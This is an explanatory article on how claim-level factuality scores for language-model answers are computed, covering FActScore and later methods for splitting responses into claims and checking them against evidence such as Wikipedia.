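# Scoring AI answers claim by claim: how responses are split, checked and summed into a reliability score

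## From a whole answer to a list of checked claims

When someone asks a large language model for a biography or a medical explanation, the reply often runs to several paragraphs and mixes true and false statements. Claim-level scoring is a family of methods for measuring how reliable such text is. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, checks each one against evidence, and combines the results into a single score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare systems and to train new ones.

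### The procedure and its terms

Papers in this field use different names for the same things, so this paragraph defines the main terms. A *response* is the whole text a model gives to one prompt. A *claim*, which many papers call an atomic claim or atomic fact, is a short statement of one piece of information that a reader could judge true or false. *Splitting*, which the literature calls decomposition, turns a response into a list of claims. The *evidence source* is the material the evaluator consults, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a supplied document. The *verifier* is the person, model or pipeline of programs that decides whether this material backs a claim. A claim is *supported* if the verifier decides that it does. The *factual precision* of a response is the share of its claims that are supported. An *aggregate score* is any single number computed from all the verdicts,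 for one response or for a whole system.

Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, in physics and medicine." One way of splitting it gives five claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
4. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.
5. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine.

Each line repeats her name so that a verifier can understand it without the original sentence. This rewriting is called *decontextualisation*. The claims can be checked against the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie*, which lists her birth as 7 November 1867 in Warsaw and her prizes as physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911. The first four claims are supported and the fifth is not, so the sentence scores 4/5, or 80%. Splitting the same sentence differently can give a different percentage.

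A verifier who had to pass or fail the whole sentence would fail it, for a score of 0. A sentence with the wrong city, year and prizes would also score 0. A single verdict doesn't distinguish one mistake from a fabrication, or show where the mistake is.

Pass-or-fail grading of a whole response becomes less informative as the response gets longer. Suppose a model writes a response containing 35 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 35 are right is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5%. A model that gets only half its claims right would almost never produce a flawless response of that length, so a pass-or-fail test would barely distinguish the two models. Real errors are not independent, since one mistake often leads to another, so the exact figure means little. But long responses still tend to fail strict tests even when most of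 their content is sound.

Judging sentence by sentence doesn't help much either. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which gave claim-level scoring its best-known form, counted 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Some earlier evaluators labeled such sentences "partially supported", which left each annotator to decide how much support counted as partial. Others counted a sentence as supported only if everything in it was. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with this stricter rule using two generated texts that both score zero under it, although 66.7% of the claims are supported in one and 10.0% in the other.

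### From summary content units to FActScore

The small unit of content comes from research on summarisation, where it served a different purpose, testing whether a summary had picked out the things that matter. In 2003 the Document Understanding Conference, a shared evaluation of automatic summarisers, compared each summary with a single model summary written by a person. A program cut the model summary into units of about a clause each. A judge then estimated how much of each unit's meaning the summary being tested expressed, choosing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

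People were bad at this. In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, cited a finding that judges agreed with their own earlier estimates only 82% of the time, and added that human-written summaries could score as low as 0.1 while machine summaries reached 0.5. Their alternative, the pyramid method, looks for content that recurs across several human summaries of the same documents. They called each piece a *summary content unit*, no bigger than a clause. In one example, four people had summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit got a weight of 4, while the year of the indictment, 1991, got a weight of 3 because three people gave it.

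A summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. If a summary has one unit of weight 4 and one of weight 1, and two units of weight 4 were available, it scores 5/8. The judge no longer estimates percentages of meaning, only whether a unit is present, and this made for steadier results. When the two authors annotated a set of summaries separately, their agreement came to 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which they took values above 0.67 to be good, and the scores that followed from the two annotations did not differ significantly. (Two people who invented a scheme are, admittedly, the likeliest pair to agree on how to apply it.)

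FActScore keeps the small unit but drops the weights, and its verifier compares each claim with a body of evidence instead of other people's summaries. The score also doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision because nearly everything in it is right, even though it never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Later measures such as F1@K add a term for how much a response covers.

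In the older paper, Nenkova and Passonneau held that a text has no single correct breakdown into content units, because people with different knowledge and goals would divide it differently. FActScore's definition leaves this point out and begins with the list of claims in a response, as though only one such list were possible.

### The definition and its three assumptions

Let T be the number of claims in a response y, and S the number of those that the evidence source supports. The score of the response is

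f(y) = S / T

and the FActScore of a model M is the average of this quantity over the prompts that the model answers:

FActScore(M) = E[ f(y) | M responds ]

The condition after the bar excludes refusals from the calculation, so a model can score higher than another by declining to write about obscure people. It can also score higher by writing three safe sentences where the other writes ten. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended reporting how often the model refused and how many claims it made per response alongside any FActScore.

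The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task because they are mostly made of specific, objective statements, and English Wikipedia as the source because it covers people well and is fairly consistent. They thought this pair met the three conditions reasonably well, but they did not expect the method to work for open-ended or contested subjects.

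### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues had people check the claims so that the scores would not depend on an automatic verifier. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, spread across four world regions and five levels of fame. They then asked three systems for a biography of each person: OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, the only one with a search engine. InstructGPT drafted the lists of claims, and human annotators corrected them, splitting a draft claim further in 18% of cases and merging claims in 34%. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers labelled each claim independently.

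| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Annotator agreement | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI's score was surprisingly low, since the system could in principle have copied the right Wikipedia page and scored 100%. Part of the explanation is how irrelevant claims were counted. Annotators marked a claim as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or elaborated on an earlier claim that had failed. The published percentages add up only if these claims stay in the denominator, where they lower the score as much as errors do. PerplexityAI often pasted in search results about something else, and 14.8% of its claims were labeled irrelevant. Without irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85% and ChatGPT's about 64%. The ranking of the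 three systems would not change, but a 14-point difference from one decision about the denominator is large for a score that people quote to a decimal place.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the opening, perhaps because responses begin with common facts such as nationality and profession, and perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones. PerplexityAI cited a source in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation was not a sign that a sentence was supported.

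The checking cost about 4 dollars per response, which is too expensive for testing a dozen models on hundreds of prompts. Min and colleagues therefore also built an automatic estimator of the score, and most later work has used automatic verifiers.

The systems in the table are out of date, but the procedure is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on FActScore's biography prompts in which another OpenAI model, o3, lists the relevant claims in a response, then checks them in batches of ten with a web browser and marks each one true, false or unsure. When the models under test could also browse, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of its claims wrong and o3 got 5.7% wrong, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Models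 have very probably improved a great deal on this task, but comparing that 1.0% with ChatGPT's 41.7% from 2023 does not show by how much. The older figure counts every claim that Wikipedia did not support, including irrelevant ones, whereas the checker in the newer test lists only relevant claims and searches the whole web.

OpenAI also publishes a *response-level error rate*, the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. This is closer to the old pass-or-fail verdict, and it matters to a reader who intends to rely on the whole text. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which is based on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, 12.7% of o3's claims are wrong and 22.0% of its responses contain at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim-level figures include minor errors and the response-level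 figures do not, so the gap between them is narrower than it would be if both used the same definition of error.

Academic work has stayed close to the original design. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of training models to be more accurate. For long responses, they still used 495 of the FActScore biography prompts, split each response into claims, and computed precision as S/T. They also point out that the common automatic measures give credit for any supported claim, even one unrelated to the prompt. The 2023 annotators would have marked such a claim irrelevant, which would have lowered the score.

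### How well the assumptions hold

On the first assumption, annotators agreed 88 to 96% of the time, which is high, though some of that agreement would arise by chance. When Min and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause, about 70% came from claims on which two careful people could reasonably differ, and only 21% from labelling mistakes. For example, hardly anyone would describe the actor Chadwick Boseman as a producer, but he did produce one music video. Biographies are about the easiest material to judge this way, so the share of debatable claims is probably higher elsewhere.

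Weighting every claim equally is convenient, but few people would say it reflects what readers care about. One sentence in the study listed television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared. It yielded eight claims, of which four were supported, for a score of 50%. Two of the supported claims were that "ASAP" is a TV show and what the letters stand for. Neither is about Garcia, yet each counted as much as the claim that she had appeared in the show. Similarly, the wrong prize in the Curie sentence lowers the score by a fifth, as a wrong year of birth would. The pyramid method addressed this by basing its weights on what several people had thought worth mentioning, but it requires several human-written texts for every prompt.

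Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia is not always consistent. Its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. They base this on a random sample analysed with the help of an LLM-based tool. If biographies are typical, a response of 35 claims would touch on roughly one such fact, and the verdict on that claim may depend on which of the two passages the verifier reads. An error on one claim in 35 is small next to scores of 42% or 58%, but it is as large as the differences that now separate the best systems.

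### Supported and true

Min and colleagues defined the score by whether a given source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is universally true. They argued that because sources conflict, an evaluation should name a source its users trust and check claims against it. Support is easier to check than truth, but a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

In the first case, the source is wrong or misleading. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer was titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and he is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector. A verifier using that article could reasonably mark "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" as supported. But the same article says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector some decades earlier, and Min and colleagues concluded that Fischer had commercialised the device, not invented it.

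The opposite case is probably more common, because "not supported" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it does not mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another 7, annotators inferred an error from reading the whole page, often because it did not mention something they would expect it to include. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. His page does not mention this, which is some evidence against the claim but far from proof that he gave nothing.

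To see how often a true claim is marked unsupported because Wikipedia omits it, Min and colleagues searched the entire web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including a claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia omits. The sample is small, and the one-in-ten rate is probably too high for famous people, whom Wikipedia covers more fully. It may be too low for fields that Wikipedia covers less well than it covers people.

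## How a response is split into claims

Current evaluations nearly always use a prompted language model to split a response into claims. The model receives a window of text, usually one sentence with or without its neighbours. It picks out what evidence could confirm or refute, settles what ambiguous words refer to, splits that content into claims, and words each claim so that a verifier can understand it on its own. Some methods put all of these steps into one prompt, some use a separate prompt for each, and some leave steps out. Given the same response, one method can produce several times as many claims as another.

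### Choosing the text and what to check in it

FActScore splits a response one sentence at a time. Its prompt includes the sentence and examples of other sentences already split, but not the surrounding text, so a sentence that opens with "He first gained recognition" produces claims about "he". This does little harm in a biography, because the pronoun nearly always refers to the subject, and the claims are checked against that person's Wikipedia article. In an answer about a war or a court case, "he" could refer to any of several people.

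Later methods give the model more of the surrounding text. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses a splitter designed for many kinds of long answer, which reads three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains a splitter called DAD that reads two on each side. For veterinary answers, *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) supplies everything back to the last heading. A longer window can recover a name that last appeared ten sentences ago, which a window of four neighbours would miss, but the model has to read more for every sentence and probably has more wrong candidates for each pronoun.

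The next step is to decide which parts of the sentence to check. Song and colleagues object that FActScore treats every claim as if evidence could prove it true or false. Suppose the sentence about Marie Curie had also called her inspiring and generous. Splitting it in FActScore's style would add two claims that an encyclopedia is unlikely to support, and the score would drop from 4/5 to 4/7, or 57%, even though the sentence contained no new factual errors.

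VeriScore leaves out such claims and extracts only verifiable ones. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, describes these as statements of "a single event or state", with any details of time, place or relation that help identify what they are about. Song and colleagues had people judge the extracted claims across eight kinds of task, and the judges found them more sensible than those of competing methods.

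Deciding what is verifiable takes judgement. "Curie was generous" is an opinion, while "Curie's colleagues described her as generous" can be checked, and one sentence can contain both. When a splitter wrongly discards a claim, it drops out of both the top and bottom of the fraction, so if the claim was false, the score goes up and nothing in the result shows why. Kartáč and colleagues chose not to filter out unverifiable claims, for roughly this reason. Opinions are rare in veterinary answers and a wrong dose can hurt an animal, so they thought it was worse to lose an important claim than to check a few pointless ones.

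Sometimes the surrounding text does not settle what an ambiguous sentence means. In "The minister met the president before he resigned", either man may have resigned. A splitter that must choose one reading may give the verifier a claim that the response never made. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a splitter called Claimify that selects, disambiguates and extracts in separate stages. If the context does not settle which of several plausible readings is right, Claimify flags the sentence. DAD has a similar option for sentences it cannot clarify from the question and the neighbouring text. Both approaches are safer than guessing, but they leave a vaguely worded response with fewer claims that could fail.

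### The size of the pieces

In five claims, the Curie sentence scored 80%. It also splits quite naturally into three:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
2. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
3. Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics and medicine.

Only the third is false, so the score is now 2/3, or 67%. The sentence scores 0 if it is left whole. All of these lists are accurate, since every claim follows from the sentence and nothing is missing. The scores differ because a claim is marked false if any part of it is wrong, so more correct content is lost when a larger claim fails. In the three-claim list, the physics prize is marked false because it is in the same claim as the medicine prize.

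A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each small piece of information in a response is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the splitter puts g pieces into each claim. The expected score is then p to the power of g. If p is 0.9, the expected score is 90% with one piece per claim, 81% with two and 66% with four.

Finer splitting can raise or lower the score. The invented sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won the 1912 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering penicillin" scores 1/2 when split into two claims, one about her birth and one about the prize. If the prize claim is split further into field, year and reason, the sentence has one true claim and three false ones, and its score falls to 1/4. Finer splitting gives more weight to the most detailed part of a sentence, so the score drops when that part is wrong.

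In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same responses by claim and by sentence. They gave five models FActScore's biography prompts and a second set of questions on science and geography, and had a language model compare each claim or sentence with the relevant Wikipedia article. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72.3% of claims and 46.2% of sentences were correct. Across all models and both sets of questions, the gap between the two percentages ranged from 16 to 30 percentage points. The size of the unit explains only part of the gap, because the researchers dropped subjective claims before grading but kept every sentence.

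Sentences contained about five claims on average. If errors were independent and each claim had a 72.3% chance of being right, about 20% of five-claim sentences would be entirely right, but the observed figure was 46%. Some of the difference may come from the grader being more lenient with whole sentences, but much of it is probably because errors cluster in some sentences and leave others with none. Only two of the five models changed places when scored by sentence instead of by claim. On biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a point ahead of Flash by claims and slightly behind it by sentences. This suggests that the choice of unit is unlikely to change the order of models whose scores are far apart, though it can when they are close.

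Methods described as producing small units differ in how small those units are. Magomere and colleagues compared the average number of claims that four splitters extracted from the same kinds of text. The first three in the table used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth, DyDecomp, used a larger Llama model and learns whether to split a text at all.

| Splitter | Claims per sentence, ChatGPT biographies | Claims per answer, Microsoft Copilot |
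|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 11.1 | 72.6 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 2.9 | 28.0 |
| DAD | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| DyDecomp | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The Copilot figures for FActScore and VeriScore come from an earlier study with a similar set-up. One false claim in a Copilot answer lowers its score by 1.4 percentage points if the list has 72.6 claims and by 3.6 points if it has 28. The number of claims also depends on which model does the splitting. Min and colleagues' human-corrected lists had 4.4 claims per sentence for ChatGPT's biographies. Llama, using FActScore's method without human correction, produced more than twice as many from sentences of the same kind.

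A natural smallest unit would help. Wanner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, looked for one in philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that every fact is composed of atomic facts, each a property of an individual thing or a relation between things. Later work in the tradition of Donald Davidson treats events as things too, so a birth can have its own place and date. On this view, the smallest claim states one property of one thing, or one relation between two. Wanner and colleagues manually re-split the 21 example sentences from FActScore's prompt to meet this standard, so that a model could learn from them.

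They also compared their method with others by counting how many of the resulting claims the original text supports, and they found that a text's FActScore depends on how the evaluator splits it. The score is therefore not a property of the model that wrote the text alone, but also of the splitting method. *DnDScore* (2024), a later paper with the same lead author, reports that the Russellian method split text more finely than the other methods compared and stayed faithful to it.

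Even so, the method can produce trivial and repeated claims. *DnDScore* applies it to a sentence that credits Liam Neeson's fame in the mid-1990s to his starring role in the film *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg, and gets six claims. One is that *Schindler's List* is a film, which hardly tests the biography. Another, that he gained recognition for the role in the mid-1990s, combines two earlier claims. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, similarly objects to measuring quality by the number of supported claims, because a splitter can raise that number by rewording the same claims. A model can also inflate its own score with trivial and repeated claims.

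The best claim size may depend on the verifier. Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter with rewards only for correct formatting and accurate verdicts, and it began to produce larger claims. On FELM, a collection of ChatGPT answers, the average fell from 5.05 claims per answer before training to 3.40 after. Scores from a splitter tuned to one verifier may therefore not be comparable with scores from a splitter tuned to another.

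### Claims that stand alone

Splitting a response separates a claim from the words that made it clear. *DnDScore* uses "Prince Daniel" as an example of an ambiguous name, which could mean the husband of Sweden's Crown Princess Victoria or a thirteenth-century ruler of Moscow. The claim "Prince Daniel was born in 1973" is true of the first man, but a verifier that checks it against an article about the second will reject it. If the previous sentence had mentioned Sweden, a reader of the full response would have known which man was meant.

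Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, conclude that fully atomic claims are the wrong thing to check. They propose slightly larger "molecular" claims, which they judge by decontextuality (how well the claim stands alone) and minimality (how little information the rewriting adds to make it stand alone). "Prince Daniel of Sweden was born in 1973" does well on both. "Prince Daniel of Sweden, who married Crown Princess Victoria in 2010 and once ran a chain of gyms, was born in 1973" stands alone just as well but contains two more statements that could be wrong.

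Additions like these undo some of the splitting. In the Neeson example, rewriting turns the first two claims into statements about "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland". The claims are meant to cover when and why he became famous, but now they also include where he comes from. If the response had given the wrong origin, a strict verifier would fail both claims, plus a third if the origin was also listed as its own claim, so one mistake would count three times. A verifier can avoid this by ignoring the added phrase, but it has to distinguish the words that make the claim from those that only identify the person.

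The published version of *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) describes the two operations as having conflicting purposes, since splitting isolates facts and rewriting inserts information. To resolve this, the verifier judges the small claim in light of the added context. The context identifies the person the claim is about, but the verifier doesn't have to confirm the context itself.

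The choice makes a large difference to the score. In the preprint, the same biographies scored 33.00% when the claims were only split and 45.97% when they were also decontextualised. This 13-point rise is close to the 16-point gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT in the 2023 human study. The verifier may have been unable to match pronouns and bare names to anything when the claims were only split, which would explain the rise. However, a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. A splitter that adds well-known details to a doubtful claim may make it look better supported than it is.

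The order of the steps varies between methods. Claimify and DAD resolve references in the sentence before splitting it, so each claim starts from clear wording. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits the sentence first and repairs the list of claims afterwards. In its example, a sentence says that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, and the split leaves the second claim beginning with "He". One check looks for every name and date from the sentence somewhere in the list, and it misses the problem because "Albert Einstein" is in the first claim. Another check examines each claim separately and catches the pronoun, and a repair rule then inserts the name.

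Tran and colleagues allow a language model only one attempt at repairing compound claims, because it can create new ones while fixing the old. Their rule-based test for claims that need further splitting examines grammatical structure. In a manual check of 200 claims, it had a false-positive rate of 4%, compared with 19% for a search for words such as "and" or "because". Such a search can wrongly flag a claim that contains "Paris and Berlin" but makes only one statement.

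### Measuring the quality of a split

Authors look for mostly the same qualities in a good split, though they name them differently. A list is *faithful* if every claim on it follows from the response, whether or not the claim is true. It has good *coverage* if it includes everything in the response that evidence could confirm or refute. *Atomicity* means that each claim makes one statement, *uniqueness* means that no claim repeats another, and *clarity* means that a reader can understand each claim without the response.

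Unfaithful claims can lower or raise the score. If the splitter invents something false, the evaluation counts the error against the model that wrote the response. Huang describes a splitter that instead rewrites a false date of birth to match the evidence. The verifier then accepts the claim, and the response gets credit for a date it did not contain. A capable language model might well make such a correction unprompted, because its training data often includes the right date.

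The better methods now differ little in faithfulness. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, and another method tied with it. Coverage is harder to assess because one sentence can mix facts with opinions, and a good splitter should extract only the facts. They therefore scored coverage both for whole sentences and for the elements within them, and Claimify scored highest on both. To test clarity, they counted missing context only if it changed the verdict on a claim. Claimify was the least likely to leave out such context.

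Huang's measures are more mechanical. A classifier judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails. Completeness is the probability, according to the classifier, that the claims taken together amount to the original. For repetition, the method groups claims that entail one another and computes

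se = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims that fall into group C. The five Curie claims form five groups, which gives 1.61 with natural logarithms. If the splitter adds "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", the new claim forms one group with the two separate claims about her birth, and the value falls to 1.24. A splitter that returns the whole sentence untouched gets full marks for correctness and completeness but 0 here. The value also rises with the number of distinct claims, so a long sentence tends to score higher than a short one even if the splitter handles both equally well.

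The classifier limits what we can conclude from these figures. Huang trained it on splits that a language model had made from the summaries of 180 Wikipedia articles. It was right 99% of the time on test pairs made in the same way, but only 72% of the time on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset. The best general classifier in the comparison reached 94% on MultiNLI. Huang's classifier may have learned one model's way of splitting better than it learned entailment. If so, it would favour splitters that split text in a similar way.

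Reading the claims by hand avoids this problem, though it limits the size of the sample. Kartáč and colleagues examined the claims drawn from 120 randomly chosen segments of veterinary answers, most of them about a sentence long. They found problems in 11 segments, or 9%. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, the splitting was incomplete in three, a reference was unresolved in two, and the claims were uninformative in one. They found no invented claims and no omissions.

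The team then corrected the 11 faulty lists by hand and reran the rest of the procedure. The scores of those segments, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.07, up or down. Across all 120 segments, the average change was 0.006, which is small compared with the effect of choosing another level of granularity. The error in the average score would be even smaller, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. The errors matter more to someone reading a single answer, since an answer of 30 segments would contain about three faulty lists at this rate. The sample is also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 16%, and the team was checking its own splitter.

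Magomere and colleagues compared their own splitter with others. They split 25 responses with DAD, FActScore's prompt, VeriScore and a prompted Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which gave 429 sentences to assess. Three co-authors independently judged whether the claims were verifiable, coherent, clear, complete and unique, without being told which method had produced them, and the majority label was final. All three gave the same label in 74 to 93% of cases, depending on the quality. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.5 to 0.88, so some qualities were much easier to judge than others.

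DAD scored well throughout and beat the far larger Llama model on most of the five qualities. FActScore's lists were as complete as DAD's and VeriScore's but scored close to zero for uniqueness, with claims such as one stating that a date is a date. That score exaggerates the repetition, because each sentence got a single yes or no for uniqueness, and a list of 11 claims could fail if just one of its 55 pairs overlapped. The blinding was probably imperfect too, because a list of 11 claims is easy to tell from a list of two.

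These results may not carry over to other subjects. Kartáč and colleagues cite *MedScore*, by Heyuan Huang and colleagues, which evaluated both methods on medical answers. FActScore's method produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, while VeriScore often left content out. Both methods come out worse here than in the blinded comparison, and omissions can do the most damage in medical answers.

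### Implication and emphasis

Audits of this kind check whether each claim follows from the text and whether the list is complete. A list can pass both checks and still omit something that readers would infer from the response. Tran and colleagues give the example of a sentence that reports a $50 billion stimulus from the Prime Minister and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%, joined by "and". They treat the two halves as independent claims, but many readers would infer that the stimulus lowered unemployment. If unemployment had fallen the month before the stimulus, a verifier could accept both claims, and the sentence would score 100% even though it gave those readers a false belief.

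DAD includes a step that identifies relations such as cause, time, comparison and attribution so that the claims preserve them. This helps when a response states the relation outright. For example, "Critics say that the drug causes headaches" should not become "The drug causes headaches", and the claims should keep a "because". When a response only implies a cause by joining two statements with "and", there is little to preserve, and a claim that stated the cause would go beyond what the response said.

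Even with the country's name added, the second half of the stimulus sentence does not give the month, the definition of unemployment or the edition of the statistics, which agencies often revise. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that decontextualising resolves references but does not specify the quantity, period, population or measure that a claim is about. A faithful splitter cannot add these details if the response never gave them, so the verifier may accept the claim because the rate was 3.8% at some point.

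Splitting a response into claims also removes its emphasis. A response about a medicine might devote nine statements to its benefits and mention a fatal interaction in half a sentence near the end. The split produces ten claims of equal standing, and even if all ten are supported, the list doesn't show how easy the warning was to overlook. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one sentence at a time can also miss relations between sentences. If a response states that a dose is safe and adds in the next sentence that this applies only to adults, a splitter given only the first sentence will produce the claim that the dose is safe.

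## How each claim is checked against evidence

After a splitter has produced a list of claims, a verifier labels each one. Most automatic verifiers form a search query, retrieve passages, show the best ones to a judge (usually a prompted language model), and turn its reply into a label. Any of these steps can go wrong, and readers cannot tell from the final score which one did.

### One claim through a checker

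The simplest search query for checking a claim is the claim itself, such as the false claim from the Curie sentence, "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine." Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Dense search turns the claim and the passages into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's, so it can match "won" with "was awarded".

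*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rankings. A passage scores 1/(60 + r) in each list, where r is its position counted from zero, and the program adds the two scores. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/60 + 1/62, or 0.033, about twice the score of a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other. A second model then reads the 40 best passages alongside the claim and reorders them, and the judge receives at most eight.

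Suppose one of the eight comes from the Nobel Prize website's page on Curie, which lists only her prizes in physics and chemistry. Nothing on the page denies that she won a prize in medicine. The judge has to infer that the list is complete, and models often decline to make inferences of this kind. In one of the tests, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. Human annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the judge model did not. (The model arguably had a point, since a film can be both.)

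Turning the judge model's reply into a label can also fail. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that refutes it. In its written reasoning, the judge model concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program then found no supporting passage for that verdict, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

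To see how common such failures are, Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through a checker built on a small model with 9 billion parameters. They first had it search tiny collections made from the annotators' evidence, so that almost any search would succeed. The checker still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received the complete evidence. The judge withheld a verdict on 15 of them, and the program's rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. One rule requires an extra check of any claim that reports what somebody said. The program applied this rule to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

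### Two labels or three

Fact-checking datasets usually have three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that people checked on the web, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence. Factual precision needs only two, because each claim is counted either as supported or as not supported. *MiniCheck* (2024), which trains small verifiers, uses two labels from the start because outright contradictions are rare in its test data. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the judge choose among five labels, then counts both "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" as non-supported.

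Merging the "contradicted" and "undecided" labels does no harm as long as the reader remembers that an unsupported claim may still be true. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) report the labels separately in *FactReasoner*, which shows how much merging can hide. They ran several checkers on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 FActScore study. Using VeriScore's verification prompt and passages from Wikipedia, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labeled an average of 12 claims per biography as supported, 18 as undecided and almost none as contradicted. Counting the undecided claims as failures gives a precision of 38%, while leaving them out gives nearly 100%, both far from the 62% of claims that human annotators had found supported in the FActScore study.

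Counting "no evidence found" as "false" lowers the scores of models that write about poorly documented subjects, such as village history. Reporting the undecided claims separately would at least let readers see how much this affects a score.

A third label creates a difficulty because judges differ widely in how readily they use it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judge models identical passages for 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. Depending on the judge, between 17 and 82 of the claims ended up as "not enough information". Most of these results came from the judges abstaining, and the rest came from the program's rules.

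### Retrieval from a fixed corpus

FActScore's automatic estimator retrieves passages for each claim from a fixed copy of Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether they support the claim. *MiniCheck* estimates that checking each claim against five documents takes roughly 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. The main advantage of a fixed corpus is that the evidence stays the same between runs. Researchers can also check whether the corpus contains the answer, which is rarely possible with a live web search.

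Pavlíček and colleagues used this property in the second half of their experiment. They replaced the tiny collections with a full Wikipedia snapshot, divided into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, a dataset of claims derived from Wikipedia, and from 74% to 57% on its successor FEVER 2.0, which contains claims that people wrote to mislead checkers.

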